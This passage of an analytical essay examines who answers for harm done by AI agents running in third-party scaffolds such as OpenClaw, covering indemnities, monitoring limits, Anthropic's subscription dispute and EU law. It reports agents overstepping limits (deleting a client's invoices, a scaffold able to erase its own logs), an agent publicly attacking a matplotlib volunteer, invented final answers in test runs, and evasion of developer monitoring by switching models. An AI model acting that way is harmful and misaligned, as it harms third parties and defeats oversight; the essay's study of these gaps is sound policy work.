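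The dental practice signed neither contract, so the cap does not apply to it, and it could sue Anthropic for the full $20,000 if the law gave it a claim. The indemnity would then determine whether Anthropic could recover the money from the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper probably broke no usage rule, so Anthropic would have to argue that the claim related to the customer's inputs, because the scaffold had sent the practice's file names or contents to the model. The bookkeeper could answer that the practice was suing over a deletion, not the inputs.

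OpenAI would have an easier argument under its 2025 agreement, which requires the customer to cover any claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer followed every rule. An operator's agent could easily count as an application. The customer's liability to OpenAI would then be unlimited, while OpenAI would owe the customer at most a year's payments.

Both developers give customers an indemnity in return, but only for claims about copyright and other intellectual property. Both exclude claims that arise from combining the model with technology the developer did not supply. An operator who uses a third-party scaffold always makes such a combination, although the exclusion should apply only if the combination caused the claim.

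These allocations can change. In April 2026, the US government approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement that removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. In that version, the liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence, and OpenAI cannot suspend an agency merely for breaking a policy. Governments are unusual customers, and US law generally prevents federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. Still, the deal shows that OpenAI can accept more of the risk when a customer has enough bargaining power, which a bookkeeper who clicks "I agree" does not have.

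An indemnity is also worth only what the person who gave it can pay. If the bookkeeper is bankrupt, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to pay any judgment against itself and would have little chance of recovering the money.

### Why a maintainer may owe nothing

Many maintainers publish their scaffolds under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice and the licence with it. Its last paragraph disclaims all warranties and all liability, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The Apache licence, also a common choice, has a similar disclaimer but allows a company to sell its own warranty if it protects the other contributors from any resulting claims.

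These disclaimers are reasonable for software that volunteers give away, but a disclaimer is only clearly effective against someone who accepted the software on those terms. The dental practice never downloaded the scaffold, so the licence might not stop it from suing the volunteers. Some legal duties also cannot be disclaimed.

A scaffold's maintainer may have no contract with the model's developer. The maintainer might include code for calling Claude but never run it, testing the software only with a free model on a home computer. Other people could then use the scaffold with their own Anthropic keys. Anthropic could suspend their accounts, but the maintainer would not have one.

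AI companies can get outside developers to accept terms when those developers need something from them. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* form a contract with anyone who makes a custom app or connector for ChatGPT, covering its development, publication and operation. Anthropic likewise has a policy for software listed in its directories. The maker of a ChatGPT app needs OpenAI's platform to reach users, but the maintainer of an independent scaffold can publish it on GitHub without asking OpenAI for anything.

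### A tax return, clause by clause

A volunteer publishes a scaffold under the MIT licence. A tax firm downloads it, connects it to Claude with the firm's own API key, and uses it to prepare clients' returns. One client's file is so long that the scaffold summarises it, leaving out the client's second job, so the return understates the client's income. An employee approves the return without reading it, and the firm files it. The client pays $15,000 in penalties and accountants' fees.

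If the client sues the firm, the usage policy gives the client no right to compensation, because it is between the firm and Anthropic, but it would be useful evidence. Preparing someone's tax return is on Anthropic's high-risk list, so a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the result before the client receives it. Clicking "approve" does not meet that requirement. Anthropic also requires firms to tell clients that AI was involved, so this firm broke a second rule if it didn't.

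The firm pays the client and tries to recover the money, first from Anthropic, whose model filled in the wrong figure. The firm had accepted Anthropic's terms by the time it first used the API. Those terms provided outputs "as is" and made the firm responsible for checking whether they were suitable. Even if Anthropic had broken its side of the contract, a firm with a $300 monthly bill could recover at most $3,600.

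Next the firm tries to hold the volunteer responsible, because the volunteer's scaffold dropped the second job from the file. But the firm took the software under the MIT licence, so it has accepted that the volunteer is not liable.

The client's lawyer adds Anthropic to the lawsuit because it has more money than the firm. Anthropic can demand that the firm take over its defence because the claim concerns a use that broke the usage policy. If the defence costs $40,000, the firm's total bill rises to $55,000. The firm could owe less only to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law.

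Anthropic can also warn the firm, slow down or suspend its access, or end the contract if the firm doesn't correct the breach within 30 days. It cannot make the volunteer fix the summary, so other firms using the scaffold may still file the same kind of return.

Now suppose the employee was a qualified tax preparer who read the return carefully, but the scaffold displayed only its own summary of the client's file. The preparer could easily have missed the second job, and the firm might have complied fully with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would have to rely on the weaker argument that the claim related to the firm's inputs. If the firm had used an OpenAI model under the 2025 agreement, it would still have to cover OpenAI for a claim related to the firm's application.

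The contracts therefore nearly match the view that whoever built or ran the agent should answer for it, except that the person who built the scaffold pays nothing. This is sensible when the employee approves a return without reading it, but much harder to defend when the employee was careful, because the volunteer could have fixed the summary for every firm with one correction.

### No duty to report a more capable scaffold

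Neither developer's published terms require a maintainer to test whether a scaffold makes a model more capable, or to report it if it does. Anthropic's hardware rules come closest. They advise users to assess the risks before connecting a model to a machine. Anthropic's API customers must also answer reasonable requests for information about their use, but Anthropic can make these requests only to customers, and only when it knows enough to ask.

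Anthropic can also designate some models as "Covered Models", which lets it keep and review the text that customers send and receive, even if it had promised a customer not to store it. Anthropic could review that text to look for a dangerous new scaffold, without relying on the maintainer to report it.

OpenAI used to find out about new applications in advance. The changelog of its usage policies mentions an "App Review" in March 2022. That October, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it replaced the requirement to register applications with automated and manual monitoring. Auto-GPT appeared less than five months later. OpenAI's new approval rule partly restores the old system for companies that resell access, but not for scaffolds.

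OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, partly on the grounds that training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. A scaffold can also give a model abilities that the developer's safeguards were not designed for, but the scaffolded model still runs on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can filter its replies or cut off access. A newly trained model can run anywhere.

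A conscientious maintainer may find it difficult to investigate whether a scaffold makes a model more dangerous. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. It allows evaluation and benchmarking, so a maintainer can measure how many bugs a scaffold fixes, but may hesitate to test whether it also helps a model make weapons. Anthropic permits security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, although its filters may block the work until the user joins a verification programme.

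### A clause to close the gap

A useful clause would need to define who must report, what they must report, and what the developer must do in response. It could require any customer that publishes or sells a scaffold to notify the developer if the scaffold raises a model's score on a named public test by at least 10 percentage points over the developer's own result. The customer would have to report within 30 days of learning of the gain and include the versions of the model and scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. The developer would then test the combination for dangerous abilities, since most scaffold maintainers lack the secret test tasks and the expertise to do so.

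The clause would also need to protect people who report. The developer should promise to keep unpublished code confidential, allow the tests needed to confirm a gain, and not treat a report as an admission of fault. Without these protections, a maintainer would have good reason not to measure gains at all.

A 10-point trigger would produce false alarms if the tests were small. Suppose a new scaffold and the developer's own each solve half the tasks on average. On 100 tasks each, the new scaffold would still score at least 10 points higher about 9% of the time. With 400 tasks each, that would happen less than 1% of the time, but the test would cost four times as much. A public coding test could also miss a scaffold that improves hacking and little else.

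Developers have good reasons not to add such a clause. It would bind only maintainers who have accepted the developer's terms, and a criminal who had built a better hacking scaffold would ignore it. A developer could reach everyone else by requiring operators to use only registered scaffolds, but this would exclude many harmless projects and bring back something like the App Review that OpenAI abandoned. Asking maintainers to pass the rules on in their licences would not work well either, because a licence that restricts what software may be used for does not meet the standard definition of open source.

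The clause also creates a competition problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding scaffolds and it would entitle them to early news of a rival's best results. A start-up might reasonably doubt that the information would stay with the safety team.

The clause would also add little for public scaffolds. A developer can download OpenClaw like anyone else and, by the earlier estimate, could afford to retest popular scaffolds regularly. Requiring hundreds of volunteers to do part of that work would be slower and less reliable.

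The case for a reporting clause is stronger when a company sells a scaffold as an online service and keeps the code private. The model developer cannot download that scaffold, while the company already has an API contract, can afford to run tests, and probably measures the scaffold's performance for marketing. Limiting the duty to such companies and having them report to an independent evaluator would avoid most of the objections. This would leave out volunteers, but developers can test volunteers' scaffolds without permission.

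## Whether anyone can see and stop a scaffold

A developer can halt any agent that depends on its hosted model, because the scaffold needs a reply from the model for each step. Knowing when to halt an agent is much harder, since the developer sees text and the damage usually happens on somebody else's computer.

### What each party can see

A scaffold usually resends the conversation history with every call, so the model's developer receives the standing instructions, the operator's request, and any file contents or error messages the scaffold includes.

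The text gives much less context. The names of the bookkeeper's files, for example, would not have shown whether there was a backup, or whether a client was relying on the only copy. The developer learns what a command did only if the scaffold reports it. The operator's purpose can be even harder to judge, since a hired security tester and an intruder may send very similar requests. And if a scaffold splits its calls between two companies' models, each company sees only part of the work.

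Model developers can see more when they run the whole agent. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that checks the tool use and internal reasoning of OpenAI's own agents, then sends suspicious cases to people. With an outside scaffold, OpenAI still has the reasoning, because its computers produce it, but relies on the scaffold for the results of each action. Even the internal system reviews a session only after it ends, which would have been too late for the invoices.

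The number of calls is another obstacle. A person might send a chatbot dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Software therefore has to do most of the checking. Suppose 100 of the ten million agent sessions a developer handles each day are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alerts, but it would also miss more dangerous sessions.

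A maintainer that only publishes code sees none of these sessions. It can see what passes through its own services, such as ClawHub, the marketplace where OpenClaw's users share add-ons called skills. OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 moderation issues there in one month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills an automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The project can remove a bad skill from the marketplace, but it cannot tell what an agent is doing with one that is already installed.

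The operator can see the most, since a decent scaffold logs every command on the operator's machine. But many people use an agent so they don't have to watch the work, and they may read the log only after something goes wrong. An agent with full access to the machine could also delete or change the log, so a careful operator would keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

Outsiders usually see only what an agent does. Someone who receives an abusive message from an agent may have no way to find out which model wrote it, which scaffold sent it or who was running the agent.

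### Ways to stop an agent

| Method | Who can use it | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a reply | Developer or cloud company | One step of the task | The scaffold may ask again, and filters also block harmless work |
| Suspend an account | Developer or cloud company | Every agent that uses the account | It often comes after the damage, and the operator can go elsewhere |
| Check which program is calling | Developer | Scaffolds that connect in an unapproved way | The same scaffold can connect with an API key |
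| Change a default setting | Maintainer | Risky behaviour in new installations | Old copies remain, and operators can change the setting back |
| Revoke permissions or close the program | Operator | Further actions on that machine or account | Somebody has to notice the problem |

When a developer refuses further calls, the agent's loop stops at the next step, but any command the scaffold has already started will keep running, and any job it has scheduled will still run. Stopping halfway can also do damage, for example if an agent moving customer records to a new system has deleted a batch of originals but not yet written the copies. The operator can check whether this has happened, but the developer cannot easily tell.

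A blocked reply may also have unexpected effects inside the scaffold, such as the invented final answers in the Magentic-One runs described earlier.

Changing a scaffold's defaults could prevent more accidents than any of the model developer's methods. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents of this kind "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the machine in one loop. A maintainer can separate some of these, for instance by making the scaffold ask before it runs a command that came from a web page, but the model developer cannot do this from its own data centre.

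Spending limits are a newer way to control a scaffold. In November 2026 Anthropic began testing "linked billing", which lets someone pay for an outside app's use of Claude from their own account without giving the app an API key. Users can see what each app costs, set a monthly limit or disconnect it at any time, according to *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”*, a report from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Apps still in testing must have a limit of $50 or less. Being able to disconnect an app is useful, and a limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop overnight. But a limit would not have saved the dental practice's records, because deleting three years of invoices takes only a few cheap calls.

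### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

Anthropic tried several times in 2026 to restrict outside scaffolds that connected through the login for a flat-rate Claude subscription. It continued to let operators use OpenClaw, OpenCode and similar software with an API key and pay per token.

#### January and February

On 9 January, Anthropic blocked subscription logins in outside tools without warning, according to Garry's List, a site strongly critical of the decision. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed the block on X. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some users by mistake. By the next day Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of, and OpenCode had released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

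In February, Anthropic changed its documentation for Claude Code to forbid using subscription logins in "any other product, tool, or service". After an outcry, the company said nothing was changing, as Engineer's Codex recounts. Anthropic's current page has narrower wording, but the company reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice.

#### The April cut-off

On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside scaffolds the next day. Anthropic also emailed its customers. *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, a discussion thread that reproduces the email, gives the deadline as noon Pacific time on 4 April. The rule would apply first to OpenClaw and later to all other outside scaffolds. Subscribers could still use them with a Claude login if they paid for "extra usage"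 on top of the subscription.

Anthropic's help pages confirm most of this. One lists a one-time credit for customers who had switched on extra usage and had subscribed by 3 April, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. In another, *Log in to your Claude account*, the company reserves the right to charge the use of outside tools to these credits instead of the subscription.

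The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher and that Steinberger called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers. According to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*, he and a colleague, Dave Morin, had tried to talk Anthropic out of it. Steinberger's new employer, OpenAI, stood to gain from the dispute. Steinberger later complained that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's standing instructions after an Anthropic employee had publicly approved OpenClaw's way of connecting.

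#### The change that lasted two hours

In May, Anthropic announced that paid plans would support outside scaffolds again from 15 June, but with a separate monthly credit. It paused the change about two hours after announcing that it had begun, according to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 (*Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms the pause. The Agent SDK is Anthropic's own kit for building agents. In its June update, Anthropic stated that the kit and "third-party app usage" would still draw on subscription limits. This seems to contradict the April rule. In July, a user of the independent scaffold Pi reported that it displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill outside scaffolds by the token. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces the warning. Most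 likely, the June update covered only outside apps built on Anthropic's kit, since 字母榜 quotes the withdrawn announcement as applying to apps that log in through the kit. Anthropic's short notice doesn't make that distinction, so an operator could easily have misread it.

#### Credits in October

On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. The two Max plans include $100 or $200 a month, and a team can get up to $500, according to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), another Chinese report. The $20 Pro plan includes none. The credits work in any outside scaffold that accepts a Claude API key, but unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*

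The credits did not reopen subscriptions to outside scaffolds. Anthropic's notice about them includes the sentence "Nothing changes for your plan". A Max subscriber who connects OpenClaw with an API key still pays by the token, with the first $100 or $200 free. At the price 新智元 gives for Opus 5.5, $100 buys five million output tokens and leaves nothing for input, which makes up most of the text in a long loop.

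### Google's bans and OpenAI's welcome

Google's response was harsher, at least by its customers' accounts. A customer complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw*, that Google had permanently suspended paying users without warning for connecting OpenClaw to its coding tool. The customer said that some had used their main work accounts and that appeals brought only slow, automated rejections. Another user replied that Google had banned them for using OpenCode, although they had never tried OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, said in February that malicious use had badly degraded the service, and that Google would give people who had not known about the rule a way to regain access.

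The customer objected mainly to the penalty Google chose. Google already limits how much each subscriber can use in five hours and in a week, so it could have slowed down anyone whose agent reached the limit. This is a good argument against permanent bans for a first offence. It is a weaker argument for requiring Google to allow outside scaffolds at all, because most subscribers never reach their limits and Google presumably sets its prices accordingly.

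OpenAI, by contrast, worked with OpenCode to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions there, and it gives OpenClaw free use of its models. When Anthropic announced its separate credit meter in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex. OpenAI was trying to win Anthropic's customers, so these terms may not last. Axios expects every company to move away from unlimited use eventually.

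The same scaffold could therefore lead to a higher bill at Anthropic and a suspended account at Google, but be welcomed at OpenAI. If the three companies were acting on a shared judgement about the dangers of scaffolds, their rules would probably be more alike.

### Cost, telemetry and lock-in

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its restrictions. In January, Shihipar emphasised telemetry, the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Outside scaffolds that posed as Claude Code did not send this data, and they produced unusual traffic. This made it hard for Anthropic to find bugs and help customers, who often blamed the model for the scaffold's errors. In April the main reason was capacity. Anthropic wrote in its email that outside scaffolds put "an outsized strain on our systems", and Cherny told customers that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party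 tools", as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported.

There is good evidence for the cost problem. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* found that running an OpenClaw assistant would cost $25 to $50 a day after the cut-off, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. The most expensive Max plan cost $200 a month. 字母榜 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. If just 10,000 of them each used $25 worth of Claude a day, the total would have been $7.5 million a month at API prices, while their users paid at most $2 million in subscriptions. Anthropic's loss would have been smaller than the difference, because its own costs are lower than its API prices by an unknown amount.

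Telemetry is a weaker explanation. Anthropic doesn't object to the same scaffold when it connects with an API key, even though it may send no more diagnostic data that way. API customers do identify themselves correctly, which helps Anthropic tell one program's traffic from another's. That is a reason to ban impersonation, but the April rule also covered scaffolds that identified themselves honestly.

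Critics thought Anthropic was mainly protecting Claude Code. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Invidious Musings preferred OpenCode's interface and argued that blocking the use of Claude subscriptions with it lets Anthropic neglect its own product. Garry's List compared the policy to the music industry's fight against its own customers.

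Anthropic had also cut off competitors before. VentureBeat recounts that in June 2025 it gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied directly. That August it ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. In January 2026, staff at xAI lost access to Claude in the coding tool Cursor, and a co-founder told them that Anthropic was applying the policy to all its major competitors. Those decisions were about rivals' use of Claude, so they are only indirect evidence of Anthropic's motives for charging OpenClaw users more.

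The two motives, recovering the cost of heavy users and favouring the company's own scaffold, are hard to separate because the policy served both. But a company concerned only about cost could have applied the same token limit to every scaffold. Anthropic might answer that agents would still cost it more under the same limit, because an agent can run up against it all day while subscribers who type into an app mostly stay well below it.

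The October credits weaken the accusation of lock-in a little, because Max subscribers can spend them in a competitor's scaffold but not in an interactive Claude Code session. Pro subscribers, who have the least money to spend on API tokens, still don't have that choice. Cost is probably the best explanation for the timing of the April cut-off. Whatever Anthropic intended, heavy use of someone else's scaffold costs a Claude subscriber more than heavy use of Anthropic's.

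The reasons given in Shihipar's January explanation, the April email and the help pages do not include outside scaffolds making Claude more capable or more dangerous. The restrictions would not have addressed that concern anyway, because the same scaffolds could still connect with an API key. The dispute shows that a developer can detect and restrict popular outside scaffolds when it has a commercial reason to, but not whether it could recognise a dangerous one that nobody had heard of.

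### Two incidents and who answered for them

#### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post in February 2026 was running in OpenClaw. Shambaugh had rejected its code change because matplotlib had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent researched him before publishing the post, which accused him of insecurity and prejudice. It later posted an apology.

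Some days later, the agent's operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. It ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched it between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it was doing. The operator had let it run for about six days after the post appeared.

This case was fairly mild, but nearly every method of control failed. Any developer that handled the call in which the model wrote the post could have blocked it, but a harsh blog post about a named person is not unusual enough to trigger most filters. OpenClaw's maintainers could not see the agent. The operator could have shut the agent down at any time but was slow to do so. Shambaugh could close the code change but had no access to the blog.

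Shambaugh did most of the work of answering the accusations by publishing a detailed account of what happened. The operator gave an explanation anonymously, so Shambaugh could not easily have gone to court. No developer or maintainer publicly accepted responsibility for the post.

#### The espionage campaign in Claude Code

The other case involved much more serious harm and a scaffold written by the model's developer. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few important decisions.

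Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. It banned the accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its tools for detecting similar campaigns.

Anthropic answered for this attack in the sense that it investigated, suspended the accounts and told the public. The people who ran the campaign did not answer for it, and losing an account is little deterrent to a state-linked group. The organisations that lost data had to deal with the consequences themselves.

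The case is good evidence that a developer can trace a large operation through its own records, but it also shows the limits of those records. The attackers had wrapped Claude Code in their own software. Anthropic had the advantage of having written Claude Code, the scaffold at the centre of the operation, but the attackers still broke into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them. If they had used an independent scaffold with an API key, Anthropic would have had the text of the calls but less other information.

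The espionage campaign sent thousands of requests, which gave Anthropic a pattern to look for, whereas Shambaugh's critic needed only a few calls to write a blog post. A developer that looks for unusual traffic to detect misuse will find large campaigns more easily than single harmful acts.

### Moving to another model

A developer can refuse to serve an operator, but it can't make the operator stop. Anthropic blocked OpenCode's users in January, and by the next day they could connect to ChatGPT subscriptions. Axios reported that some OpenClaw users looked into running models on their own machines after the April cut-off. The customer who complained about Google's bans said the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax were advertising their compatibility with OpenClaw to attract such customers. An operator who switches models this way keeps the scaffold, its memory and its permissions.

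The companies behind other hosted models can also refuse service. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no such control built in. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so most operators would rent them from a hosting company, which could monitor the calls. But a determined group could rent the computers and run the model itself, and nobody outside the group would see anything.

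A developer might discover that its newest model can hack skillfully when run in a particular scaffold, and block every account that uses the two together. If open-weight models catch up at the same rate, criminals could have a similar agent in about three months without using the developer's service. It could take longer, because overall test scores don't reliably predict any one skill and the scaffold might not suit the open-weight model. It could take less time if another company's hosted model is already good enough.

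Three months can still be valuable. Software companies could use the time to fix the flaws that the agent was good at finding, and many would-be attackers lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves. Blocking also works better against careless people than determined ones, provided the careless don't switch models for some other reason. The bookkeeper, who only wanted to delete duplicate files, would probably not have rented servers to get around a block, but might well have moved to a cheaper model after a price rise and taken the same unsafe scaffold along.

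Operators who have done nothing wrong can move elsewhere more easily. A developer that bans people for connecting the wrong program may therefore lose sight of many harmless agents and any dangerous ones among them. If it charges them for using a metered API instead, it can still see their calls. Anthropic's choice to charge for outside scaffolds is therefore better for oversight than Google's choice to suspend accounts, even if neither company chose its policy for safety reasons.

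### A trial with planted agents

Developers publish little evidence showing how well they can police scaffolds. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, for example, describes a case the company caught, but nobody can count the cases it missed. An independent evaluator could estimate the share missed by planting test cases and counting how many the company catches.

The evaluator would open ordinary accounts and run 100 agents on harmless copies of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network built for the purpose. The developer's management would agree to the trial beforehand, but the staff who watch for misuse would not know which accounts were the evaluator's. A third of the agents would run in the developer's own scaffold, a third in popular ones such as OpenClaw, and the rest in a scaffold written for the trial. The evaluator would record how many agents the developer stopped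 and how far each had got.

If the developer caught 90 of the 100, its true detection rate for such tasks would probably lie between 83% and 94%. The differences between the three groups would be just as informative, although with so few agents only large differences would show up. A developer that caught the agents in OpenClaw but missed those in the unfamiliar scaffold would be recognising software it already knew, which is little help against a criminal who writes something new. If the developer did much better with its own scaffold, Anthropic's argument about telemetry would deserve more weight.

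The developer would also have to report how many innocent customers it blocked over the same period, since it could catch every planted agent by suspending everyone. Anthropic's mistaken bans in January and the 460 appeals at ClawHub suggest this number might not be small.

Several developers would need to take part at once, because an agent that divides its work among their models, as the one that attacked Shambaugh did, may look harmless to each of them. The evaluator could run some of the planted agents that way. It could let others move to a second company as soon as the first bans them, then measure how many hours they take to resume work.

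## What the law assigns to each party

In the European Union and the United States, the bookkeeper would probably have to pay for the deleted invoices. Developers have most of the legal duties to test and report, and volunteer maintainers have hardly any duties. It is much less certain whether a victim can recover money from a developer whose model does damage in someone else's scaffold. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

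### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems, the finished software that people use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model comes under both sets of rules. The model's provider has duties for the model, and the agent's provider and deployer have separate duties for the agent.

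A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. (Confusingly, "operator" in the Act is an umbrella term that includes both.)

| Party | Probable role | Main duties | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks | How far its duties extend to other people's scaffolds |
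| Company that sells an agent | Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; much more if the use is high-risk | Which uses count as high-risk |
| Volunteer maintainer | Possibly none | Few or none | Whether a scaffold without a model is an AI system |
| Operator | Deployer, if the use is professional | Few, unless the use is high-risk | Whether assembling the agent also makes the operator its provider |

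A downloaded scaffold is hard to classify because it contains no model. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, and the volunteers' code cannot do that until someone connects it to a model. If the bookkeeper completed the system by adding an API key, they might be both its provider and its deployer, since the Act also covers systems people put into service for their own use. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* confirms that one party can have both roles.

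The dental practice is probably not a deployer, because it had no control over the bookkeeper's software. The law firm cites an example from the EU's guidelines in which a company that hires an advertising agency, but has no control over how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has not settled how the AI Act applies to agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that the Act does not define an agent and calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary".

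### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. For this to happen, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the modification to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. An indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

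If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

Building a scaffold involves no model training, so its maintainer's training compute is zero. An agent may use a lot of computing power while it works, but that power goes to running the model, not training it. The maintainer also has no access to a hosted model's weights, and the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model.

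The Commission's reasoning fits scaffolds better than its threshold does. The Commission wants anyone who makes a large modification to a model to take on a provider's duties, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the change will affect the risk. A novel scaffold could also affect the risk in ways the developer did not foresee, even without any further training. A lawyer could point out that the one-third figure is only indicative and argue that a large enough gain in capability should count by itself.

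That argument would probably fail, because the guidelines treat building a model into a system as a different activity from modifying it. But the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The developer therefore remains the model's provider whichever scaffold people use. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use, even if it tested well at release.

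### The duty to test with scaffolds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as changing a model's scaffold, tools and computing budget, to avoid underestimating models with systemic risk. Their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could realistically get out of the model and how people are likely to use it, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. To determine likely use, signatories look at planned uses and at systems they know people have built on similar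 models.

This is more specific than most of the promises in developers' own safety frameworks. A signatory could hardly claim not to know about OpenClaw, so it should test a new model in something equivalent if it expects people to use the model that way. The Code also requires signatories to update their risk report if the model's use in other systems changes enough to undermine the original assessment. A powerful new scaffold could make an update necessary even if the model stayed the same.

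The Code does not set a safety margin or require a test of every new scaffold. It also concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a developer could follow it fully and still release a model that deletes invoices.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the money does not go to victims.

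### Open-source exemptions and high-risk uses

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from documentation duties, but only if they do not charge for the model and it poses no systemic risk. The exemption rarely covers hosted models, because their developers normally charge for access and keep the weights private.

A separate exemption that matters more to maintainers covers AI systems released under a free and open-source licence. These systems are mostly outside the Act unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or come under its transparency rules. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan.

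A general-purpose assistant could lose this exemption by accident. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidelines from May 2026, under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses. A maintainer who advertises an agent that "does everything" might therefore take on far more duties than one who adds a sentence excluding recruitment and credit decisions.

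An operator who ignored that warning and used the agent to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. The heaviest duties would then pass to the party that chose that use, which seems fair if the warning was easy to find.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The duties would not have covered the bookkeeper anyway. Nannini and colleagues list invoice processing among the ordinary tasks of an accounting agent, which becomes high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness.

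The transparency rules are already in force for new systems. According to Mayer Brown, the final guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent is reasonably likely to deal with people, its provider must build in this disclosure. With such a feature, Scott Shambaugh would have known whose agent was attacking him. But anyone who can edit an open-source scaffold can remove the feature, and an operator who wants to remain anonymous has good reason to.

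### The new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act would not compensate the dental practice. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. There are renewed calls for a liability law.

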